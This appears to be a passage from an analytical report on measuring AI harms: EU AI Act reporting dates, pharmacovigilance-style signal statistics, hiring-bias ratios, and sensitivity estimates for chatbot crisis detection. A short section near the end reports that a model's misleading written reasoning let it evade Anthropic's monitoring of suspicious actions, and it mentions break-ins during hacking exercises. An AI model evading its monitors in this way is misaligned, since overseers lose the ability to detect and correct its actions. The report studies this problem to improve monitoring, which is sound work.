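The start date of Articles 72 and 73 is hard to establish. The act's general start date was August 2, 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which isn't named in the postponement.

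This has led to two interpretations. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists both articles as applicable since August 2, 2026 to AI in one group of regulated products. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

The central bank's dates are probably the better guide in practice. The postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements that monitoring under Article 72 is supposed to check, so the two articles have little to apply to until those sections take effect. The amended Article 111 supports this reading, because it says the act covers a high-risk system on the market before the chapter's start date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards.

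That exemption will last longer than the delay. A private employer's hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes significantly could run for years without being subject to either duty. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The Commission's guidance on Article 73 is also late. It was due by August 2, 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September, and Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft in August 2026. The omnibus also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027, three months before the first of the later dates.

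### A statistical threshold from drug safety

Drug regulators have a numerical threshold for such patterns. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send them reports of suspected side effects, but the reports don't show how many people took the drug or how many side effects went unreported. The proportional reporting ratio can be calculated without those numbers because it compares reports only with other reports. It is the share of one drug's reports that concern a particular side effect, divided by the same share for all other drugs in the database.

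The same calculation works for complaints about AI models. In this invented example, a regulator has 4,400 complaints:

| | Delusions | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One model | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other models | 30 | 3,970 | 4,000 |

Delusions account for 3% of the complaints about the first model (12 ÷ 400) and 0.75% of those about the others (30 ÷ 4,000), a ratio of 4.

A ratio of 4 could be due to chance, so the regulator also calculates a chi-square statistic, which measures how far the counts are from an even spread. Delusions make up 42 of the 4,400 complaints. If they were equally common for every model, the first model would have about 3.8 of them, but it has 12. For each of the four inner cells of the table, the regulator squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The four results add up to about 19.5.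 If the model were no different from the others, chance would produce a value that high only about once in 100,000 comparisons.

Stephen Evans and two colleagues at the British medicines regulator published the classic rule in 2001. A combination of drug and side effect becomes a signal if it meets three conditions:

- the ratio is at least 2
- chi-square is at least 4
- there are at least 3 cases

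The invented model passes all three. The first condition excludes differences too small to matter much, the second excludes most flukes, and the third prevents one or two unusual reports from setting off an investigation. (Evans and colleagues used a slightly more cautious version of chi-square, which gives about 17.2 here.)

The rule produced 481 signals when it was tried on 15 newly marketed drugs. About 70% were side effects that doctors already recognised, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying illnesses, and 17% needed further investigation. This was a good result for a screening method, because it found many real side effects and left the regulator with about 80 cases to examine instead of many thousands of reports.

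However, more comparisons produce more false signals. A regulator that checks 50 models for 40 kinds of complaint makes 2,000 comparisons. Chance alone would push chi-square above 4 in about 90 of them, and the complaint would be unusually common in roughly half of those and unusually rare in the rest. The other two conditions remove some of these false signals, but the regulator should still expect to investigate models that have nothing wrong with them.

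### Why a signal doesn't prove cause

The model with 12 delusion complaints may be encouraging delusions. It may also be popular with people who are already unwell, or have users who talk to it for longer. Several complaints could be about the same person, if the user, his sister and a journalist each filed one. The ratio is the same in each case, so it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

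An investigator would start by removing duplicates and reading the conversations. If the complaints began within days of an update, and the updated model affirms delusional beliefs in scripted tests while the old one doesn't, the case against the update is fairly strong. An AI company can also give the old version to a random half of its users and compare the two groups, which a drug maker can't easily do after release. Once the company has good reason to think the update is dangerous, though, it should withdraw the update from everyone.

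Publicity can distort the ratio in either direction. If a newspaper reports that the model encourages delusions, twelve more users might complain about conversations they had months ago. The count would rise to 24 of 412 and the ratio to 7.8, although the model behaves as before. If the newspaper writes about a rival instead, delusion complaints about the other models might rise from 30 to 120. The first model's ratio would then fall to about 1 and its signal would disappear.

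Unrelated complaints can also distort the ratio. If a billing error brings the first model 1,600 extra complaints, its 12 delusion complaints become 0.6% of the total, and the ratio falls to 0.8. A company could therefore look safer than its competitors because it gets more billing complaints. Regulators can reduce this problem by leaving billing complaints out of the comparison, and a random sample of conversations would avoid relying on complaints at all.

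### Detecting a change over time

The proportional reporting ratio compares a model with other models, so it will miss a harm that grows in all of them at once. A cumulative-sum chart can reveal such a harm because it compares a model with its own past. Factories have used these charts since the 1950s to detect when a machine drifts slightly out of adjustment.

An operator might normally receive about 100 complaints a week about harmful advice, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10. If an update raised the average to 110, nobody would notice from one week's figure, because ordinary weeks often reach 110 too.

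The chart keeps a running total of the excess. The operator first picks a reference value halfway between the normal level and the increase it wants to catch, in this case 105. Each week:

new total = old total + this week's complaints − 105, or zero if the result is negative

In an ordinary week the count is usually below 105, so the total keeps falling back to zero. After the rise, each week adds 5 to the total on average. Suppose the alarm level is 40 and the weekly counts are 104, 112, 109, 118, 98, 115 and 119. The total goes to 0, 7, 11, 24, 17, 27 and 41, so the alarm goes off in the seventh week, even though no single week's count was remarkable.

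The alarm level determines how the operator trades delay against false alarms. If the weekly counts follow a bell curve, the averages are roughly these:

| Alarm level | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting a rise to 110 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 9 months | 4 weeks |
| 30 | 2 years | 6 weeks |
| 40 | 6 years | 8 weeks |
| 50 | 18 years | 10 weeks |

Raising the alarm level by 10 adds about two weeks of delay but makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. That seems worthwhile for one chart about a minor harm. A lower level is easier to defend if each complaint concerns dangerous medical advice, because users will have made about 44 extra complaints before the alarm at a level of 20, compared with about 100 at a level of 50. A regulator running 100 charts at a level of 40 should expect about 15 false alarms a year.

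A simpler rule would raise an alarm whenever a single week reached 130. It would produce a false alarm about once in 14 years but take 44 weeks on average to detect the rise to 110. The chart with an alarm level of 50 detects the rise in a quarter of that time and has fewer false alarms.

Complaints also rise when a service gains users, so an operator whose traffic grows by 10% will see the chart's alarm go off even if its chatbot is no more harmful than before. The operator should therefore chart complaints per million conversations. A harm present since launch will not show up on the chart, because the starting level is taken as normal.

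### The four-fifths rule

In the United States, employment discrimination guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 set a numerical threshold for patterns. If an employer selects people of one race, sex or ethnic group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often, this generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure disadvantages the group with the lower rate.

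Suppose a screening program passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The women's pass rate is 70% of the men's (42 ÷ 60), which is below the 80% threshold, so the program fails. The gap is also statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one this large only about once in 90 times.

With small numbers, the two tests can give conflicting results. If the program passes 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 60%, which is worse than before. But chance would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time, and if one more woman had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 80%.

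When the groups are very large, a gap can pass the ratio test even though it is very unlikely to be due to luck. If the program passes 60% of 50,000 men and 58% of 50,000 women, the ratio is almost 97%, well above the threshold. But the chance of getting such a gap by luck is less than one in a billion, and 1,000 fewer women than men go on to an interview. AI makes this case more common because one vendor's program may screen applicants for hundreds of employers.

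The 1978 guidelines cover both conflicts. A smaller difference can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small and the result isn't significant. The drug-safety rule is stricter because it requires both a large ratio and a significant result. For hiring, it would be sensible to investigate either a large difference or a significant result, and to combine several months of data when the groups are small.

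The four-fifths ratio also depends on the outcome counted. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 96% of another has an approval ratio of 98%, but it refuses the second group twice as often.

The rule's legal standing is weaker than it was. It has never been a statute, and courts treat it as a rule of thumb. In 1991 Congress wrote the underlying liability into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers practices that disproportionately exclude a group even without intent to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases the lowest possible priority, and the federal employment commission later told its staff to close its pending ones. An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a claim of this kind proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. Since 2023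 New York City has also required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish selection-rate ratios from an independent audit, but it sets no minimum ratio.

### Forms, counts of use and pooled reports

Drug regulators can calculate their ratios because companies report side effects in a standard format with a shared medical vocabulary. AI has no equivalent, so one operator might file a complaint about delusions under "mental health" and another under "inaccurate answer", and the two would not be counted together. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no agreement on how to analyse incident data or compare them over time.

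Official forms for reporting serious AI incidents have begun to appear. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) offered a draft form for high-risk systems. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a separate form for the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission wants its approach to match the OECD's common reporting framework. These forms should make serious incidents easier to compare, but like the reports on critical safety incidents in California and New York, they don't cover ordinary complaints, where a pattern would usually show first.

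Outsiders also seldom know how many people use a system, so they can't tell how common a problem is. Twelve complaints from a million users are more worrying than twelve from fifty million. Colorado's draft rules would help a little by requiring chatbot operators to provide conversation counts.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes classifying each kind of harm by phase, much as epidemiologists follow a disease. A harm might move from rare emergence to rapid expansion, and then become endemic if nobody controls it. Regulators could tighten supervision or order an audit when a harm enters a worse phase. The method already works with public data, but accurate results depend on better reporting of how many people are exposed. Without it, a harm could appear to enter rapid expansion because journalists started covering it. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor has the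 same weakness, since it collects its cases from news reports.

The failure to pool complaints across operators may be the most serious gap. Suppose six operators had built their chatbots on the model with 12 delusion complaints, and each had received two of them. No operator would have the three cases that the drug-safety rule requires, so each could reasonably attribute its own to chance. Only someone who saw all 400 complaints would find the signal.

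In the EU, incident reports go to different authorities, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. The omnibus partly fixes this. When one company develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, incident reports will usually go to the EU's AI Office, which will pass the information to a national authority. Reports about systems that other companies build on the model will generally still go to national authorities, so the six operators' complaints would remain separate even if their chatbots counted as high-risk.

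Operators could pool ordinary complaints without sharing conversations. Each large operator could send a regulator a quarterly table with the number of conversations and the number of complaints in perhaps twenty shared categories, broken down by model version. The regulator could then calculate the ratios and run the charts itself. It would also have to standardise how users complain, because an operator that puts a report button under every reply will receive more complaints than one that hides an email address in its terms of service.

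## How is detection accuracy measured?

An operator can measure its system's precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real cases, by having reviewers read them. Sensitivity, the share of real cases that the system flags, is much harder to measure because the missed cases are among the unflagged conversations, which nobody has a reason to read.

### Estimating what the system missed

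Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations in a month. Its classifier flags 10,000 of them, and reviewers confirm that 4,000 of the flags are correct, so precision is 40%. The reviewers could instead check a random sample of 1,000 flagged conversations and estimate the precision to within about 3 percentage points.

To estimate sensitivity, reviewers also read a random 10,000 of the 9,990,000 conversations that the classifier didn't flag and find 3 real cases. If the other unflagged conversations contain real cases at the same rate, the classifier missed about 3,000 cases and caught 4,000 out of roughly 7,000, a sensitivity of 57%.

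An estimate based on three cases is very rough, because another random sample could easily have contained one or six. The 95% range for the number of missed cases is about 600 to 8,800, which puts sensitivity between 31% and 87%. Even this imprecise estimate takes the operator more than 800 hours of reading, at five minutes per conversation.

Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by concentrating on conversations that the classifier almost flagged. Suppose 90,000 of the unflagged conversations scored just below the cut-off, and the other 9.9 million scored well below it. Reviewers read 2,000 from the smaller group and find 60 real cases, which implies about 2,700 in that group. They read another 8,000 from the larger group and find none.

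| Unflagged conversations reviewed | Real cases found | Estimated sensitivity | 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 at random | 3 | 57% | 31% to 87% |
| 2,000 near the cut-off, 8,000 low-scoring | 60 and 0 | 60% | 35% to 66% |
| 2,000 near the cut-off, 40,000 low-scoring | 60 and 1 | 58% | 48% to 64% |

The second method takes the same effort as the first, but its range is a little more than half as wide. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring conversations, because finding no cases in a sample of 8,000 doesn't rule out several thousand among all 9.9 million. If the operator ignored that group, it could report a range of 53% to 66%, but it would be assuming that its classifier never gives a real case a very low score. That assumption is most likely to fail for users who write in code or in a language the classifier handles badly.

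Reviewers' errors also matter more in a random sample than among flagged conversations. If reviewers mistake one in a thousand harmless conversations for a real case, they will add about 10 false cases to the 3 real ones, and the estimated sensitivity will fall from 57% to 24%. A second reviewer should therefore check every case the first reviewer finds in the sample.

Companies may be reluctant to spend reviewers' time on conversations that are almost all harmless. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it already has to read.

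### A second detector

A cheaper method is to run a different detector over the same conversations. If the second detector finds 3,000 real cases and the first caught 2,400 of them, the first has an estimated sensitivity of 80%. The estimate is too high if both detectors tend to miss the same cases, which is likely when both are language models that were trained on similar text.

Slingshot AI used a method of this kind to audit its mental-health chatbot, Ash. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit; four of the paper's six authors work for the company. A language model checked 20,000 random conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December, four times each for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The model flagged 800 conversations. Ash's own classifier had caught 456 of them, and clinicians who read the other 344 found 80 real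 cases.

The classifier caught at most 85% of the real cases that the second model flagged (456 out of 536), and that assumes all 456 were real. But the chatbot gave the user crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed. One user invented a code that used shapes for self-harm and colours for the level of risk. The classifier didn't react to the later coded messages, but the chatbot understood them and pointed the user to help.

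Stamatis and colleagues put the failure rate of the whole system at 0.38%, or 3 out of 800. That figure is too low, because the 800 include 264 conversations in which clinicians found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Among the real cases they identified, the rate is 0.56%, which is still low. The true rate could be higher, as the researchers acknowledge, because clinicians read only conversations that the second model had flagged. If clinicians had also read a random 2,000 of the other 19,200 conversations and found no cases, the researchers could have been fairly confident that the second model had missed no more than about 35.

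The two halves of the audit aren't directly comparable because the second model's threshold for flagging a conversation rose from one positive reading out of four in September to three in December. It flagged 576 conversations in September and 224 in December.

### What counts as a real case?

All these calculations treat the reviewers' judgments as correct. In the Ash audit this was reasonable, because pairs of clinicians agreed 97% of the time on whether a conversation contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

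Clinicians agree much less about urgency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) asked 50 clinicians to sort 112 written cases into four levels, from routine care to immediate assessment. Two clinicians who rated the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.50, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. At least three quarters of the raters agreed on a single level in just 62 of the 112 cases.

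A classifier that sorts users by urgency could therefore disagree with a clinician more than a third of the time and still be no worse than a second clinician. This is a problem for rules such as Colorado's, which require escalation for "severe" signs, because an operator's measured accuracy would depend partly on which clinicians it hired to check the results. The operator could limit this by having several clinicians rate each test case and reporting results separately for the cases on which they agreed.

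Even when clinicians all agree, they can judge only what a user wrote. What happens to the user later is also an imperfect guide, and the operator may never learn of it. For example, a man who gets help after seeing a crisis notice and never attempts suicide may have been a real case that the system handled well, but someone looking only at the outcome would count him as a false alarm.

Companies also define a correct flag differently. According to Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users*, the classifier on Claude.ai is meant to flag fictional scenarios centred on suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts. Flagging a novelist's story about suicide is correct under that definition but a false alarm under one that covers only people at risk. Two companies could therefore report very different precision for classifiers that behave identically.

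Counting by user instead of by message can change the result even more. Suppose a classifier catches only 30% of alarming messages, and a user in crisis sends 20 of them. If each message has an independent chance of detection, the classifier will flag at least one of them 99.9% of the time, so the company could truthfully report a sensitivity of 30% per message or nearly 100% per user. False alarms build up in the same way. With a specificity of 99.99% per message, about one in ten harmless users would trigger a false alarm over 1,000 messages.

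### How common are signs of crisis?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for both units:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, whereas the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without intent. Some users appear in more than one row.

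ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. If the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent hasn't changed, that is at least 1.5 million people a week.

Estimates of how many users are in crisis depend on the accuracy of detection. A classifier with a specificity of 99.9% would flag 0.1% of users even if none were in crisis. That is two thirds of the 0.15% that OpenAI reported for suicidal planning. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the reported rates of such rare events, and that its figures may change substantially. It also says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, but it doesn't give its system's precision or sensitivity.

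The psychiatrists and psychologists who worked with OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. These figures don't measure how well experts agree about which users are in crisis.

### Why test scores look different from real use

OpenAI also tests its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each kind of risk. In October 2025 an updated version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 91% of the conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the version released in August. For psychosis and mania, the score rose from 27% to 92%.

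Neither version fails that often in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that staff built the tests around cases in which existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. This also exaggerates the improvement, because the old model will score low on a test made from its own failures, and a new model would score better even if it failed just as often in other conversations. OpenAI's estimate for real traffic, a 65% reduction in bad replies to difficult mental-health conversations, is better evidence of progress, though it depends on the company's own detection and grading.

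OpenAI's newer figures are harder to interpret because the company gives no starting values. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 64% to 96%.

### Tests by outsiders

The 112 written cases from Weilnhammer and colleagues were also used to test 15 chatbots from eight companies. Each chatbot received one message per case and had to choose a level of urgency. In 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%), the chatbot recommended care within 24 to 48 hours when the person needed it immediately. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because all the chatbots were tested on the same 28 emergencies.

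Of 786 wrong answers, 97% overstated the urgency, and the chatbots correctly classified only about a fifth of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. They reported high confidence in nearly every answer, including all 23 missed emergencies, so their confidence did not help identify the dangerous errors. In those emergencies, they often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly but justified a lower urgency level by pointing out that there was no active suicidal intent or violence.

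The test was easier than real life. Its messages had a median length of 564 words and contained every relevant fact, whereas someone in crisis may write only a few words and leave out an overdose. Each chatbot was told in its instructions that it was assessing psychiatric urgency. The test also wasn't fully independent of the industry, because two of the authors work at Microsoft AI and Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings.

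Simulated users can reveal information gradually, as real people do, but they have to be convincing. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) evaluated VERA-MH, an automated safety test in which one language model plays a user talking to a chatbot. The results supported the reliability of the test's automated safety scores, but clinicians gave mixed ratings for how realistic the simulated users were and how well they showed the intended level of risk.

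Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for children, tested ChatGPT itself before and after OpenAI launched special settings for teenagers in August 2026, and published the results in *ChatGPT for Teens*. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers then sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds. ChatGPT named a hotline, a suitable professional or another medical resource in 77% of the 201 cases before the launch and 74% after it. It also gave such a resource in reply to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD that the psychiatrists thought didn't need one.

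A chatbot may recognize a crisis without giving a hotline number. In the same 201 cases, the share of replies that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Similarly, Stamatis and colleagues say that in their field, the right reply to someone who mentions a suicide attempt from years ago may be to keep talking. But laws like California's require a referral, so omitting the number still matters for compliance.

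The parental alerts did worse. Testers used more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent, to write explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for between five minutes and an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI later said that alerts don't work until accounts have been linked for about three hours. Only some of the test accounts had been linked that long. An older account produced two alerts, one about self-harm and one about disordered eating, during a test that included 251 prompts calling for a crisis resource. OpenAI may not intend to send a separate alert for each message, so this result can't be read as a sensitivity of 2 in 251, but it shows that good detection does little to help a parent if the later steps fail.

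### Errors hidden in an average

Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 90% across 10,000 real cases. If 9,500 of those cases are in English, the system could catch 92% of them but only 52% of the 500 in other languages. A random sample of unflagged conversations would contain too few of those 500 cases to reveal the difference, so the operator would have to sample each language separately.

Dialect can also increase false alarms. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers for offensive language labeled tweets by African Americans as offensive up to twice as often as tweets by others. A crisis classifier might make similar mistakes with slang that was rare in its training data, and its overall precision would not show the problem.

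Teenagers often disclose suicidal thoughts indirectly and gradually. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* found that chatbots had become much better at responding to explicit statements such as "I want to end it", but that results for simulated teenagers were mixed overall. In one test it covers, researchers posed as a 13-year-old who self-harmed, and 44% of the chatbot's replies contained harmful content. Detection can also fail earlier, when a chatbot doesn't recognize that the user is a teenager. Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teenage settings, even after testers said they were 13.

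Long conversations are another weak point. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but give an unsafe answer after many more messages. By October 2025 the company estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. In 2026 it added short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another for a limited time.

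A test has to reproduce these conversations accurately to measure the problem. Some researchers paste all the earlier messages into a single prompt, which saves time but puts the warning signs close together. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, point out that this format also changes the position of messages and can leave out the model's earlier replies. A chatbot could pass such a test and still miss warning signs that a user gives over three evenings.

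An update can change the results for individual topics without changing the average much. In the tests of ChatGPT's teenage settings, the share of replies with any resource fell by 3 percentage points, but the share that gave a hotline number fell from 63% to 3% for depression prompts and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use prompts. The tests took place one after the other, so a change in the underlying model might have caused the difference instead of the new settings, but in either case an operator relying on its July results would have been wrong about its September product.

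A newer model can also be more accurate overall without improving at the most important task, detecting emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 25 percentage points between two versions of Google's Gemini Pro, while sensitivity to emergencies fell by 3.6 points. The test had 28 emergencies, so that fall is a single case and could easily be chance. To detect small declines after each update, an operator needs hundreds of emergencies in its test and has to keep some of them secret so that developers don't train the model on them.

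### Measuring monitors of the model itself

Developers face the same difficulty when they monitor their models for deception or attempts to escape, and they have far fewer known cases. Anthropic eventually identified four break-ins in its hacking exercises, and its first review had found three of them. This suggests a sensitivity of 75%, but with only four cases the 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 99%, and any undiscovered break-in would lower the estimate.

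To get more cases, developers can provoke bad behaviour, or insert invented examples into a monitor's normal workload and count how many it catches. The result applies to the kinds of behaviour they thought to include, but may not apply to a model that explains its actions misleadingly. In one such case, a model's written reasoning caused Anthropic's monitoring program to miss nearly all of the model's suspicious actions.

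Some newer monitors look at a model's internal activity as well as its words. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that the company already uses monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### How laws describe accuracy

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, refers to both kinds of error in its code on illegal content. It asks certain services to compare images with databases of known child-abuse material, and to configure the software to strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall (another name for sensitivity), but it doesn't set a minimum for either. Testers can measure recall fairly easily here by cropping or compressing known images and checking whether the software still recognises them, but no comparable database exists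 for people in crisis.

Ofcom is extending its codes to harder kinds of detection. In a November 16, 2026 update to *Online Safety* (2025), it recommended that certain services use technology that can find previously unidentified child-abuse images. The recommendation still has to go through Parliament. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on technology to detect a wider range of harms.

Ofcom has a separate power to order a service to use accredited technology against terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. The technology must first meet minimum standards of accuracy. Under the draft standards in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), assessors score the developer's evidence on each question instead of applying a maximum error rate. Evidence earns 5 points if it is robust and comprehensive, 1 if it has notable limitations, and 0 otherwise.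 The technology needs at least 80% of the available points for performance testing, 40% for each other objective, such as data quality or the treatment of different groups, and 60% overall.

Under this system, a developer that documents a mediocre detector excellently could score higher than one that documents a very good detector poorly. The draft requires results showing that the technology can detect the content and is suitable for its intended use. But the only measure of error it names is the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that the technology flags. Missed cases come under "other appropriate performance metrics", which the developer can propose.

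Ofcom decided against compulsory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The UK government then published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on September 4. Ofcom must set up an accreditation process and approve particular technologies before it can order anyone to use them.

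A temporary 2021 EU regulation let messaging services scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse material despite EU rules on confidential communications. A 2024 amendment extended it to April 3, 2026. Services that relied on the regulation had to publish the number and ratio of false positives for each technology every year, along with what they had done to limit errors. They didn't have to estimate how much material they missed.

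Even a ratio of false positives can be ambiguous. In the first section's example, a company could report either that 92% of its flags were wrong or that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations. A law should therefore specify which total to divide by, as Colorado's draft does for crisis referrals.

A rule that required companies to report sensitivity would also have to prevent them from reviewing as few conversations as possible. If the operator with 10 million conversations had reviewed only 1,000 unflagged ones at random, it would have had about a 74% chance of finding no missed cases, and could then have claimed a sensitivity of 100%. The law could instead judge the operator by the lower end of the 95% range, which would give it a reason to keep looking for missed cases. The lower end would be about 10% after 1,000 reviews with nothing found, 31% after the random sample of 10,000,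 and 48% after the largest sample in the table.

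## How are missed warnings weighed against false alarms?

An operator that knows its system's sensitivity and precision still has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each missed warning it avoids. Doctors face a similar choice when deciding whether to treat someone who may not have a disease, and they have a formula for it.

### The basic rule

Suppose that acting on a real case brings a benefit B, compared with doing nothing, and that acting on a false one does harm C. If p is the probability that the case is real, acting brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × C. Acting is worthwhile if the benefit is larger:

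p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (B + C)

If B is 99 times C, the threshold is 1%. If B is only 4 times C, it is 20%.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out this rule for medical treatment. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) calls it one of the most important advances in medical decision-making, but adds that clinicians don't use it widely because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors apply. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) explains that machine-learning researchers set classifier cut-offs with the same formula.

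Anyone who picks a threshold also decides, even unintentionally, how bad a missed warning is relative to a false alarm. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

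The formula needs a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. As *To do or not to do* (2021) points out, some scores only rank cases from less to more likely. A conversation that scores 0.83 might have a 5% chance of being a real case. Scores that rank cases correctly can still lead to bad decisions. If a program divided every patient's cancer risk by ten, it would still rank the patients correctly, but a man with a 40% risk would be told 4% and would probably skip the biopsy. An operator can correct this by having reviewers read a sample of conversations at each score and count how many are real cases.

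### What a lower cut-off adds

The threshold applies to each case, so the precision of all the flags together can mislead. The first section's example had 1,000 real cases in a million conversations and three possible cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Precision | Precision of the additional flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 700 | 999 | 41% | |
| Middle | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 2.2% |
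| Low | 970 | 49,950 | 1.9% | 0.17% |

Suppose the operator shows a helpline message to everyone it flags, and the threshold for that message is that at least 1% of flags are real. The operator should stay near the middle cut-off, because moving to the low one adds 70 real cases and 39,960 false alarms, so only 0.17% of the additional flags are real. This is easy to miss because all three cut-offs look acceptable when each is judged on all its flags together.

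### Why each response needs its own threshold

Suppose a 16-year-old writes something that may mean he plans to stab a classmate. The operator could show him a helpline message, interrupt the chat, call his parents or refer him to the police. In this invented example, an unneeded helpline message does 1 unit of harm, and preventing the stabbing is worth 10,000. Each response does the same harm whether or not the plan is real, so B is the response's value when the plan is real, minus that harm.

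| Response | Chance of preventing the stabbing | Value in a real case | Harm (C) | Benefit (B) | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpline message | 1% | 100 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Interrupted chat | 2% | 200 | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| Call to a parent | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Police referral | 25% | 2,500 | 500 | 2,000 | 20% |

Referring the case to the police is the most likely to prevent the stabbing, but it has the highest threshold because an unneeded referral does 500 times as much harm as an unneeded message. If a stabbing were ten times worse than the table assumes, every threshold would be divided by ten and their order would stay the same.

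A response that seldom works should have a higher threshold, because its benefit is smaller while its harm is unchanged. If the police prevented half as many stabbings, the threshold for a referral would double to 40%. If they prevented fewer than 5% of stabbings, a referral would do more harm than good even if the operator were certain of the boy's plan. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives a similar example from medicine. A drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but has a 1% chance of causing an equally serious side effect, so only patients with a risk above 10% should take it. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

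Each threshold in the table is the probability above which a response is better than doing nothing, but an operator also has to compare the responses with one another. At a probability of 20%, a police referral only breaks even, while a call to the parents has an expected net benefit of 100 units. The referral becomes the better choice above about 27%, where its extra value outweighs its extra harm.

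In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes alert a teenager's parent when there is no real danger, and considers this better than staying silent. The company was still deciding when to contact the police or emergency services, and gave the example of an imminent threat to life when it couldn't reach a parent.

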